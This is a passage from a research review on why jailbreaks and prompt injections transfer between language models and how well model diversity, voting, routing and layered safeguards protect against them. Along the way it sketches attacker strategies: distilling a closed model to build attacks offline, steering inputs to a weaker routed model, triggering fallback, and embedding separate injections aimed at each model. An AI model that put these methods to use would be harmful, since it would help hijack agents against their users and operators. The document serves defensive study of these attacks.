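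Similar formats can't fully explain transfer between different developers' models, because many attacks in the competitions did not imitate formatting markers. The models' shared tendency to treat official-sounding or user-like text as instructions is a better candidate. Other details of training matter too. *BASIS* (2026) compared six small and medium-sized models and found that Gemma 2 2B stayed relatively robust even when the operator's instructions were weak. The paper links this to how Google tuned and formatted that family.

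### Similar internal representations

Before it answers, a language model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers called representations. If two models represent prompts in similar ways, a text that misleads one may also mislead the other, whatever the reason for the similarity.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared which prompts each model treats as similar, because the lists of numbers have different lengths in different models and can't be compared directly.

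They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found its 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts with the closest representations in that model. This gives a set of links between prompts for each model, and the similarity of two models is the overlap between their sets:

similarity = links found in both models / links found in at least one

The similarity is 1 if every prompt has the same neighbours in both models, and 0 if none of the neighbours match. If a typical prompt has 100 neighbours in each model and 44 of them are shared, the two lists contain 156 different neighbours, so the similarity is 44 / 156, or 0.28.

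The team then applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They collected ten responses to each prompt from each model, and a language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on the source model was the average score of its ten responses. A prompt succeeded on the target model if at least one of its ten responses scored 0.5 or more.

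The team measured transfer as the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target model was stronger on the source model than a prompt that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 means strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and 1 means it separates successes from failures perfectly. The team averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so the measure can't show whether attacks transfer better in one direction than the other.

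Across all 380 source-target pairs, transfer was never weak between highly similar models. It was also strong between some dissimilar models, so attacks can evidently transfer for other reasons. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

These results alone don't show that similarity causes transfer. Models in the same family are probably more similar than others, but they also tend to share data, message formats and safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change similarity directly through distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

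The distillation experiment used three pairs of models, each with a teacher and a student from different families. The only teacher outputs used in training were answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Each student also trained on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its ability to refuse.

When Gemma 2 27B was the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. For a typical prompt, the two models shared about 59 of 100 neighbours, up from about 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student then transferred better to the teacher. New jailbreaks that a program optimised against the student also transferred better than those optimised against the original model.

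An attacker could use this method to prepare attacks on a closed model without sending it any suspicious requests. The attacker would collect the closed model's ordinary answers, train an open model on them, and develop the attacks on the open model.

However, the refusals could also explain the transfer. They may have made the student harder to jailbreak, in which case the prompts that still worked on it would have been stronger and likely to do better on any target. Training another student on the same refusals but on a different teacher's answers would test this. If its jailbreaks transferred just as well to the original teacher, similarity to that teacher would not be the reason.

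The larger difference is between jailbreaks on open models and injections on agents. A jailbreak has to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests, whereas an injection may ask for something that looks harmless, such as marking an email as read, and succeed because the model is wrong about who made the request. Similar representations could help both kinds of attack transfer, but outsiders can't measure them in closed models such as Claude and GPT, which were among the most robust in the competitions.

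### Pre-training data and distillation

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Much of this text comes from the same public websites, books and code, so different models might pick up the same weaknesses before developers train them to be assistants.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The team started with 75 small models, each with 1 billion parameters, that another project had pre-trained on 25 mixes of data, with three runs per mix. Runs on the same mix differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the data. The team then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples shuffled differently for each copy, which produced 150 models.

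They then sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times. For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the success rates of individual prompts matched, after correcting for the limited number of responses. They also counted how many of one model's reliable jailbreaks, those that worked at least nine times in ten, were also reliable on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation between success rates | Reliable jailbreaks that stayed reliable |
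|---|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Models pre-trained on the same data in separate runs had weaknesses barely more alike than those of models pre-trained on different data, while models from the same run had almost identical weaknesses. Even repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because small differences in the hardware's calculations grow during training.

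This counts against overlapping data as a major cause of transfer between developers, because two companies that trained on exactly the same text would still run their training separately. But a shared training run could be a powerful cause of transfer within one company. If a developer builds several models on one pre-trained base, a jailbreak that works on one will probably work on the others.

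The choice of training data accounted for about half of the variation in models' average attack success rates, but it had little effect on which prompts worked. Developers who use similar data might therefore end up with models that are about equally robust but have different weak points.

The experiment tested jailbreaks on models far smaller than those in the competitions. The 25 data mixes probably overlap, since public datasets often draw on the same web pages, so the experiment may understate the effect of completely different data. All 150 models also had the same basic design and safety training, which may help explain why even models with different data had a correlation of 0.779.

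Distillation could link companies' models more closely than shared data does. If several developers trained their models on answers from the same few leading models, the results of Angell and colleagues suggest that each student would become more like its teacher. Their experiment doesn't show whether two students of the same teacher would share weaknesses, which matters most for transfer between developers. Companies also rarely publish enough detail to tell which models in the competitions learned from a common source.

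Distillation is more common within a model family, where smaller models often learn from larger ones. When Angell and colleagues distilled one Llama model into another, the similarity between the two hardly changed, perhaps because they were already about as similar as they could be.

### Safety training on the same known attacks

Developers teach models to resist injections by training them on examples of attacks. If developers all use the same well-known examples, their models may learn to resist the same attacks and share the same remaining weaknesses. Ye and colleagues argue that today's models mostly resist injections by recognising familiar attacks rather than by working out where a text came from.

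Training against one kind of attack can leave a model open to another. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) trained a small Qwen model to keep its answers to maths problems when a follow-up message tried to change them. On average, the attacks succeeded 18% of the time as follow-up messages, but 53% of the time when the same text appeared in a retrieved document. Training that included documents cut the success rate of attacks in documents from 65.5% to 6.1%.

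GPT-5.6 may be an example at a much larger scale. OpenAI trained it on injections from an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and it became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. But GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5 against the human-written attacks in Gray Swan's early-2026 benchmark. The new training seems to have helped far more against GPT-Red than against human attackers.

None of this shows that developers overlook the same attacks. OpenAI trained on attacks from its own private tool, and other companies presumably have private collections too. The large gaps in robustness between developers' models also suggest that their training differs in important ways.

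Good safety training can apparently remove many weaknesses that other models still have. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described a public test in which 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had all failed. He took this as a sign that the companies' training is making injections much harder.

Shared gaps in training could still explain the few attacks that beat nearly every model. If all developers train against the best-known attacks and some train against many more, the weaknesses left in the most robust models would be ones that every developer has missed. Attacks on those weaknesses would transfer very well, as the 44 attacks on Opus did.

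The competitions may themselves be making safety training more alike. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full collection to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. Training on the shared open-weight attacks could give the companies' models similar strengths and weaknesses, although training on the largely private attacks against their own models could make them more different.

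This sharing can't explain transfer in the IPI Arena, because the models were finished before the organisers had any attacks to share, but it could affect later tests. A model trained on the shared attacks may do well in tests that replay them without being much better at resisting new ones. The ART organisers planned to keep their benchmark's leaderboard private so that developers couldn't tune their models to known attacks.

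Competition attacks can also shape defences outside the model. Gray Swan says it trains Cygnal, a filter it sells, on attacks that reliably work against the latest models. If many companies put the same filter in front of different models, an attack that gets past the filter will reach all of those models.

### Stronger attacks and more resistant models

Attacks might also transfer without any specific flaw in common, simply because some attacks are better than others and some models are harder to break. Suppose each attack has a strength *a*, each model has a resistance *b*, and nothing else matters:

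probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

An attack has a 50% chance of succeeding if its strength equals the model's resistance. The chance approaches 100% the further strength exceeds resistance, and zero the further it falls below. Researchers who design exams call this the Rasch model, with a student's ability in place of resistance and a question's difficulty in place of strength. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses it to place language models and test questions on a single scale.

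Take a robust model with a resistance of 3 and a weak model with a resistance of 0.

| Attack | Success on the robust model | Success on the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 3 | 50% | 95% |
| Strength 0 | 5% | 50% |

Suppose contestants write 1,000 attacks, 100 strong (strength 3) and 900 ordinary (strength 0), and try each one once on each model. About 93 break the robust model (50 strong and 43 ordinary), and about 545 break the weak one (95 strong and 450 ordinary). About 69 break both. The transfer rate is 74% from the robust model to the weak one (69 of 93), but only 13% in the other direction (69 of 545).

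This simple model reproduces the main pattern in the competitions, even though its two imaginary AI models share no training practice. It also produces correlated failures. Attacks that broke the robust model are more likely to be strong, so they work on the weak one 74% of the time, compared with 55% for all attacks. The same explanation could account for the overlap between models in the TRAP benchmark and the success of Opus's attacks on Gemini 3 Pro.

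However, an attack's strength only describes how well it works, not why. An attack can be strong against every AI model only if the models have something in common, even if it is just that they all receive instructions and data as text. In the strength-and-resistance model, transfer between two AI models depends only on their resistances and the strengths of the attacks. This makes it a good baseline, since a specific shared cause should produce transfer that it doesn't predict.

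The baseline is too simple in at least one way. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted formulas of this kind to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The version above, in which only the difference between two numbers matters, fitted significantly worse on all eight than one that gives each question a third number, *d*, for how sharply it separates robust models from weak ones:

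probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*(*a* − *b*))

The benchmarks' questions differed about tenfold in sharpness. If attacks vary as much, two attacks of the same strength can transfer very differently. An attack with a strength of 1.5 and a sharpness (*d*) of 3 would succeed 1% of the time on the robust model in the example and 99% of the time on the weak one. With a *d* of 0.3, the rates would be 39% and 61%. The attacks from Qwen that never worked on Opus look more like sharp attacks, while a universal attack looks more like a blunt one.

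Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that a single underlying quality explained only 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. This is weak evidence about injections, because the benchmarks covered things as different as truthfulness and refusing harmless requests.

Prompt injection tests give better evidence that one strength for each attack and one resistance for each model are not enough to explain the results. *ChatInject* found that attacks in Qwen3's format worked better on Qwen3 than attacks in gpt-oss's format (54.8% against 36.0%) but much worse on gpt-oss (10.8% against 51.4%), so neither format is stronger on both models. The ranking of models by resistance can also change, as it did for Claude Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 when testers switched from replayed contest attacks to web browsing.

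If shared training helps explain transfer, attacks should transfer more within model families than attack strength and model resistance predict. The jailbreak experiment by Chang, Kuo and colleagues found this extra transfer among models from the same pre-training run. For 1,212 of the prompts, they could estimate and subtract the average effects of each jailbreak template and each harmful request. Doing so widened the gap between the correlation for models from the same run and the correlation for models that shared only their data, from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from the same run therefore shared particular weaknesses as well as a tendency to fail against strong jailbreaks.

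The competitions have not published a comparable analysis, so it is unclear whether attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 transferred unusually well to Opus because the two models are related or because the attacks were stronger. The same uncertainty applies to transfer between related models in the ART challenge.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Dziemian and colleagues could start with their existing results for more than 2,400 attacks on each of 15 models. These are enough to estimate each attack's strength and each model's resistance, then check whether attacks still transfer better within model families than the estimates predict. They would need to compare attacks within the same scenario, because some scenarios were easier for every attacker. The analysis could show whether related models share particular weaknesses, but not which part of their training is responsible.

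To test these explanations, researchers would need to train sets of models that differ in one practice at a time, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues did, but attack them with injections instead of jailbreaks. The attacks could come from a contest with random assignment and repeated replays. After accounting for the strength of each attack and the resistance of each model, each explanation predicts extra transfer among a different group of models.

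| Possible cause | Models to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Message formats | One base model, trained with the same or different markers | More transfer between models with the same markers |
| Pre-training data | Separate pre-training runs on the same or different data | More transfer between models with the same data |
| Distillation | Students of the same teacher or of different teachers | More transfer between students of the same teacher |
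| Safety training | One base model, trained on the same or different collections of attacks | More transfer between models trained on the same collection |
| Only strength and resistance | All of the above | No extra transfer in any comparison |

Similar representations don't need a row, because they would result from the other practices. The team could measure how similar each pair of models' representations are and check whether attacks transfer more often between more similar models.

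The models would have to be good enough to work as agents, and 1-billion-parameter models may not be. Pre-training larger ones takes a lot of computing. Chang, Kuo and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on a high-end A100 chip. The comparisons of message formats and safety training would take far less computing, because researchers could start from one existing open model and change only the later stages of its training.

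## What protection does using several different models give?

Using several models gives the most protection when an attack has to work on all of them. If it only has to work on one, adding a more vulnerable model makes the whole system easier to attack.

Companies can combine models in three main ways. They can give different models different jobs, so that one attack doesn't compromise them all. They can require several models to agree before an agent acts. Or they can send each request to whichever model is cheapest or available (routing), and switch to another if that one fails or refuses (fallback).

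### Different models for different jobs

A company might run its email assistant on one model and its coding agent on another so that a single flaw doesn't expose both. Ghanem notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) that security researchers made the same argument about operating systems in 2003, reasoning that if every computer runs the same software, one flaw exposes them all.

Splitting agents between equally robust models makes it less likely that one attack hijacks them all, but it doesn't reduce the average number hijacked. Suppose ten agents read the same injected text, and agents on the same model always react alike. If all ten run on a model that is vulnerable to 10% of attacks, then 10% of attacks hijack all ten. If five move to another model that is equally robust and fails independently, only 1% of attacks hijack all ten. In both cases, an attack hijacks one agent on average.

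The trade is much worse if the other model is easy to hijack. In the IPI Arena replay, 2.5% of attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3. With all ten agents on Opus, the average attack in that collection would hijack 0.25 agents. Moving five agents to Qwen3 would raise the average to about 2.8.

Giving agents separate jobs also protects less if they trust each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, including four kinds that spread through messages between agents. Two-thirds of the agents could be made to exceed the limits of their jobs in at least one way, even with instructions meant to prevent this. A coding agent that would ignore an instruction in a stranger's email might obey it when the company's own email assistant passes it on.

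### Requiring two models to agree

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for web-browsing agents. Several models receive the user's task and the web page, and the agent acts only if most of them suggest a similar next step. The paper warns that this is slower and more expensive, and that it helps less if the models share weaknesses.

The IPI Arena replay shows how much those shared weaknesses would matter for an agent that acts only when Opus and Qwen choose the same action. The share of attacks that fool both models depends on how much their failures overlap.

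| How the failures overlap | Attacks that fool both | Attacks that fool at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.3% | 54% |
| Fully nested (every attack that fools Opus also fools Qwen) | 2.5% | 53% |

If the two models fail independently, 2.5% × 53% of the attacks fool both, or about 35 of the 2,679. If every attack that fools Opus also fools the other model, the rate is 2.5%, no better than using Opus alone. The last column applies to a system in which fooling either model is enough, and the overlap hardly changes that rate.

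Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two defences that receive the same text. If attacks succeed against them at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two results, then:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If *ρ* is 0, the two rates simply multiply. The largest possible *ρ* is often well below 1, because two models can't fail on exactly the same attacks if one fails much more often. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the limit, where *p*₁ is the lower rate:

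*ρ*(max) = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))]

The correlation between Opus and Qwen can be at most 0.15. At 0.15, Qwen would stop none of the attacks that fool Opus, even though most people would call that correlation weak.

The published transfer matrix doesn't show how many attacks worked on both Opus and Qwen, but it allows a rough estimate. Attacks that first succeeded against Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Qwen's rate was probably near the top of that range because it was the weakest model in the replay. If 81% of all the attacks that worked on Opus also worked on Qwen, 2.0% of all attacks would work on both, and adding Qwen would stop about a fifth of the attacks that got past Opus.

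Pairing Opus with a more robust model could help more. The replayed attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, so the joint rate would be 0.4% if the two models' failures were independent. If 44% to 81% of Opus's failures carry over to Gemini 3 Pro, the joint rate is 1.1% to 2.0%, which is lower than Opus's own 2.5% but several times higher than 0.4%.

These rates describe one collection of attacks and don't give the odds that the next attack a company receives will work. The collection isn't a random sample, because every attack in it had already worked on at least one model and most came from successes against weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues tested the models separately, so nobody was trying to fool two at once.

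Running the same model twice may provide some of the same benefit. When the organisers reran the 44 successful attacks on Opus against the same model, up to half failed. Requiring two separate runs of Opus to agree would therefore have stopped some of them. To show that diversity helps, researchers would need to compare a pair of different models with two runs of the better one.

### Majority votes

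With three or more models, an operator can require all of them, or only most of them, to agree. The table shows both rules for Opus (2.5%), Gemini 3 Pro (16%) and Qwen (53%).

| What an attack must do | If failures are independent | If failures are nested |
|---|---|---|
| Fool Opus, used alone | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Fool all three | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Fool at least two | 10% | 16% |
| Fool any one | 62% | 53% |

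A majority vote among these three would be fooled at least four times as often as Opus alone, because the two weaker models can outvote it. Voting works better among models of similar strength. If an attack fools each of three models independently with probability *p*, it fools a majority with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Voting therefore lowers a 10% attack success rate to 2.8%, but raises a 90% rate to 97%.

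Shapira and colleagues' web-page injections succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, sometimes after slight rewording. A majority vote would have made little difference against attacks that strong, or even made things worse.

Requiring every model to approve an action is safer but blocks more legitimate work. If each of three models independently rejects 5% of legitimate actions, the agent will fail to carry out about 14% of them.

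There is direct evidence that committees of models can resist injections. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) covers attacks on models that grade other models' answers. Attacks transferred between open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, but committees of models with different architectures were still the most effective defence tested. Committees from a single model family reduced successful attacks much less, because their members tended to make the same errors.

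Voting can also reduce ordinary mistakes even when failures are far from independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that independently written programs often fail on the same inputs. Coding agents wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million random inputs.

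A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times, or two-thirds less often. If the programs had failed independently, a vote would have failed less than once on average. The team traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. An attacker can aim for such weak spots, which random inputs reach only occasionally.

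### Giving the second model a different question

A second model may help more if it doesn't read the attacker's text. Shapira and colleagues suggest a judge model that sees only the user's task and the agent's proposed action. The judge never receives the web page, so it can't read any instructions there. But if the operator also gives the judge the agent's reasoning, that reasoning may repeat the attacker's claims.

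Such a judge would easily detect an agent that starts uploading files when its task is to summarise a page. It would have difficulty detecting many IPI Arena attacks, in which the harmful action was closely related to the task. For example, marking an email as read looks reasonable for an assistant that sorts email, and the judge can't tell that the email is important without reading it.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026), a medical study, suggests that what a model is asked can matter as much as how many models are used. It covers two systems in which several AI agents discuss a patient's case. Across two model families and three sets of medical questions, working together didn't consistently protect the agents from injections. But when a model that had followed an injection was asked to check the injected text against the patient's findings, it usually rejected the text.

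### Routing and fallback

With routing, only the model that reads the attacker's text can resist the attack, and success rates can differ widely between models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that produce compliance documents and reported average attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 89.7% for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

Suppose a company sends 90% of its documents to Sonnet 5 and, to save money, the other 10% to Qwen. Attacks succeed 10.7% of the time against Sonnet and 89.7% of the time against Qwen, so using both would raise the overall success rate from 10.7% to 18.6%. Almost half of the successful attacks would be against Qwen. An attacker who could make documents look simple enough to be sent to Qwen would succeed 89.7% of the time.

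Switching to a backup model creates the same problem if an attacker can trigger the switch. In Anthropic's September coding test of Claude Fable 5.1, every successful attack was on a request that filters had redirected to the older Opus 4.8. Operators therefore need to test the backup model as well as the main one.

### How many attacks an attacker needs

Success rates for single models don't show how many different attacks it takes to break a whole group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for this:

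Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) = fewest attacks that together break a chosen share of the models / number of models

A model counts as broken if at least one attack works on it. A low SAR means a few attacks are enough. The table shows three invented groups of four models, A to D, where the attacker wants to break all four.

| Group | Available attacks | Fewest needed | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
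| Shared weakness | One attack that breaks A, B, C and D | 1 | 0.25 |
| Partial overlap | One that breaks A and B, one that breaks B and C, one that breaks C and D | 2 | 0.5 |
| Separate weaknesses | Four attacks that each break a different model | 4 | 1 |

In both the group with shared weaknesses and the group with separate weaknesses, exactly one available attack works on each model. Testing the models one at a time would make the two groups look equally robust, although the group with separate weaknesses takes four times as many attacks to break. The result also depends on the share of models that must be broken. In the group with partial overlap, one attack is enough to break half of the models, for an SAR of 0.25.

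Finding the smallest set of attacks is hard for real models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. This method can use more attacks than necessary. In the group with partial overlap, starting with the attack on B and C leaves A and D, which need one attack each, for a total of three instead of two. The published counts may therefore overstate how many attacks an attacker needs.

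The team used the measure to test whether distillation makes a group of models easier to break. They trained every model in two groups on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the number of attacks needed to break every model, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

| Group | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
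| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

The number of attacks needed fell by 47% for the six models and by 29% for the eight. Opus accounted for most of the drop in the group of six and DeepSeek for most of it in the group of eight, so neither teacher was consistently worse. After both rounds, SAR was 0.29 for the six models and 0.48 for the eight. The group with more developers was still harder to break, even after accounting for its size.

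Distillation can also weaken each model's own defences, which would reduce the number of attacks needed even if the models had not become more alike. In a third group, of ten small models, the SAR for breaking 85% of the models fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. This suggests that weaker individual defences did not cause the whole fall in SAR. Training each model on a different teacher's outputs would be a better test, because the models would be fine-tuned without sharing a source.

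These attacks were all machine-generated, targeted open models, and aimed to get harmful answers rather than hijack agents. The exact counts are therefore weak evidence about a mix of Claude, GPT and Gemini agents. But a company that buys models from several developers may still get less diversity than it expects if those models learned from the same teacher model.

### What diversity costs the attacker

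Many attacks fail against a different model. If a company using Qwen had also required a closed model to agree, none of the 95 Qwen attacks that Dziemian and colleagues published would have succeeded in the replay. Replacing Qwen with that closed model would also have stopped them, without the cost of running two models.

Using several different models helps a company more if it already has a strong one. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus failed against the other models at rates from 19% to 56%, though some of those failures were due to chance.

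The extra work a second model makes for an attacker depends on whether one text has to fool both models. IPI Arena contestants needed about 200 attempts per success on Opus and 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the attacker needs | Approximate attempts |
|---|---|
| A text that fools Opus | 200 |
| One text that fools both, if failures are independent | 2,400 |
| One text that fools both, if failures are nested | 200 |
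| Two texts, one for each model | 212 |

The last row matters because a web page or long email has room for more than one injection. An attacker could write one for Opus and another for Gemini, both meant to trigger the same action. The two might interfere with each other, and the extra suspicious text might be easier to notice. If they don't interfere, requiring the models to agree adds only about 6% to the attacker's work. Having contestants attack a pair of models together would show which row is most accurate.

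An attacker who doesn't know which models a company uses has a harder job, especially if the company changes them often. Not knowing the models matters less when an attack works as widely as those that succeeded against Opus.

### Do models from different developers fail independently?

Even models with no shared training can fail together, because some attacks are better than others. Ghanem applies this reasoning, which engineers developed for software in the 1980s, to AI systems that write, defend and test code. He argues that models coming from separate companies is weak evidence that they fail independently, because they may have learned from the same public data. He recommends measuring each pair of models by dividing their observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that the failures are independent. For Opus and Qwen, the ratio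 could be at most about 1.9.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide than the developer's name. They compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of answer *x*, and *C*(*xy*) is the size of two answers compressed as one file, the distance between them is:

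distance = [*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)] / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 180 bytes together, the distance is (180 − 100) / 120, or 0.67. If they compress to only 130 bytes together, they share many patterns, and the distance is 0.25. The team then scrambled the bytes and adjusted for the similarities that remained, such as how often each letter appeared.

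They compared these distances with how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their score for shared mistakes is 0 if two models agree on wrong answers only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they agree as much as possible. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared mistakes, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

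Pairs of models that write differently had about half as much shared error, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou also cite earlier findings that models from different leading developers often choose the same wrong answers. None of this research measures prompt injection, and two models that make the same mistake in a maths test may still react differently to instructions in an email.

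### Do layered safeguards fail together?

Many companies put several safeguards around one model, hoping one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, using jailbreaks that a program had adapted to each safeguard. One safeguard, a separate model that checks requests and answers, cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six made no clear difference on their own.

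The team then removed the strong safeguard and attacked the other six together.

| Six weaker safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| All six, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |

The prediction assumed that the combined system would fail only on requests where all six safeguards had failed separately. It failed more often than that, so its improvement over the best single safeguard was less than half of what was predicted. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

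All seven safeguards together also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. Testing each safeguard alone had predicted 60%, so combining safeguards can block far more harmless requests than separate tests suggest. The harmless requests in the test resembled harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary use would probably be lower.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found no evidence that the safeguards failed together because they worked in similar ways. The results of two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model agreed about as closely as the results of attacks on two different safeguards. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. All seven safeguards protected the same model, so the study doesn't show what would happen with several different models.

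Yang compared language models from different developers by testing whether they would stop 560 dangerous actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The study also tested a set of 174 fixed rules on the same actions.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Fixed rules and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

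To compare pairs with different error rates, Yang calculated how many independent checks each pair was worth:

*n* = ln(share missed by both) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the two models' separate miss rates (the square root of their product). If the two models fail independently, *n* is 2. For the two Claude models, *n* is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second model added much less protection than a second independent check would.

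Pairing models from different developers made little difference. Pairs that included a DeepSeek model scored between 1.26 and 1.43, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. Pairs with GPT-5.5 scored up to 1.57, but that model sent far more actions to a human for review. When Yang stopped counting those referrals as successes, the highest score fell to 1.44. Pairs that combined the rules with a language model scored between 1.80 and 2.13.

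This is good evidence that a different kind of check can add more than another model, but only for actions that the rules cover. On a set of less familiar actions, the rules missed 52.9%. Also, nobody was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

### Safeguards that don't depend on a model

Limits on what an agent may do can work even when an attack fools every model. An assistant with no way to send email can't forward a file, whatever a message tells it to do. *AgentSys* (2026) calls this system-level control and distinguishes it from making models more robust or detecting suspicious text. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), models from three developers all leaked every secret they had been told to keep, while a fixed filter on the output stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks.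 Layers of defences that relied on models made the worst leaks less severe but couldn't prevent them. Filters suit secrets because the operator knows in advance what must not get out. No simple rule can decide which emails an assistant should mark as read, so for such actions the operator must either ask the user or rely on a model's judgement.
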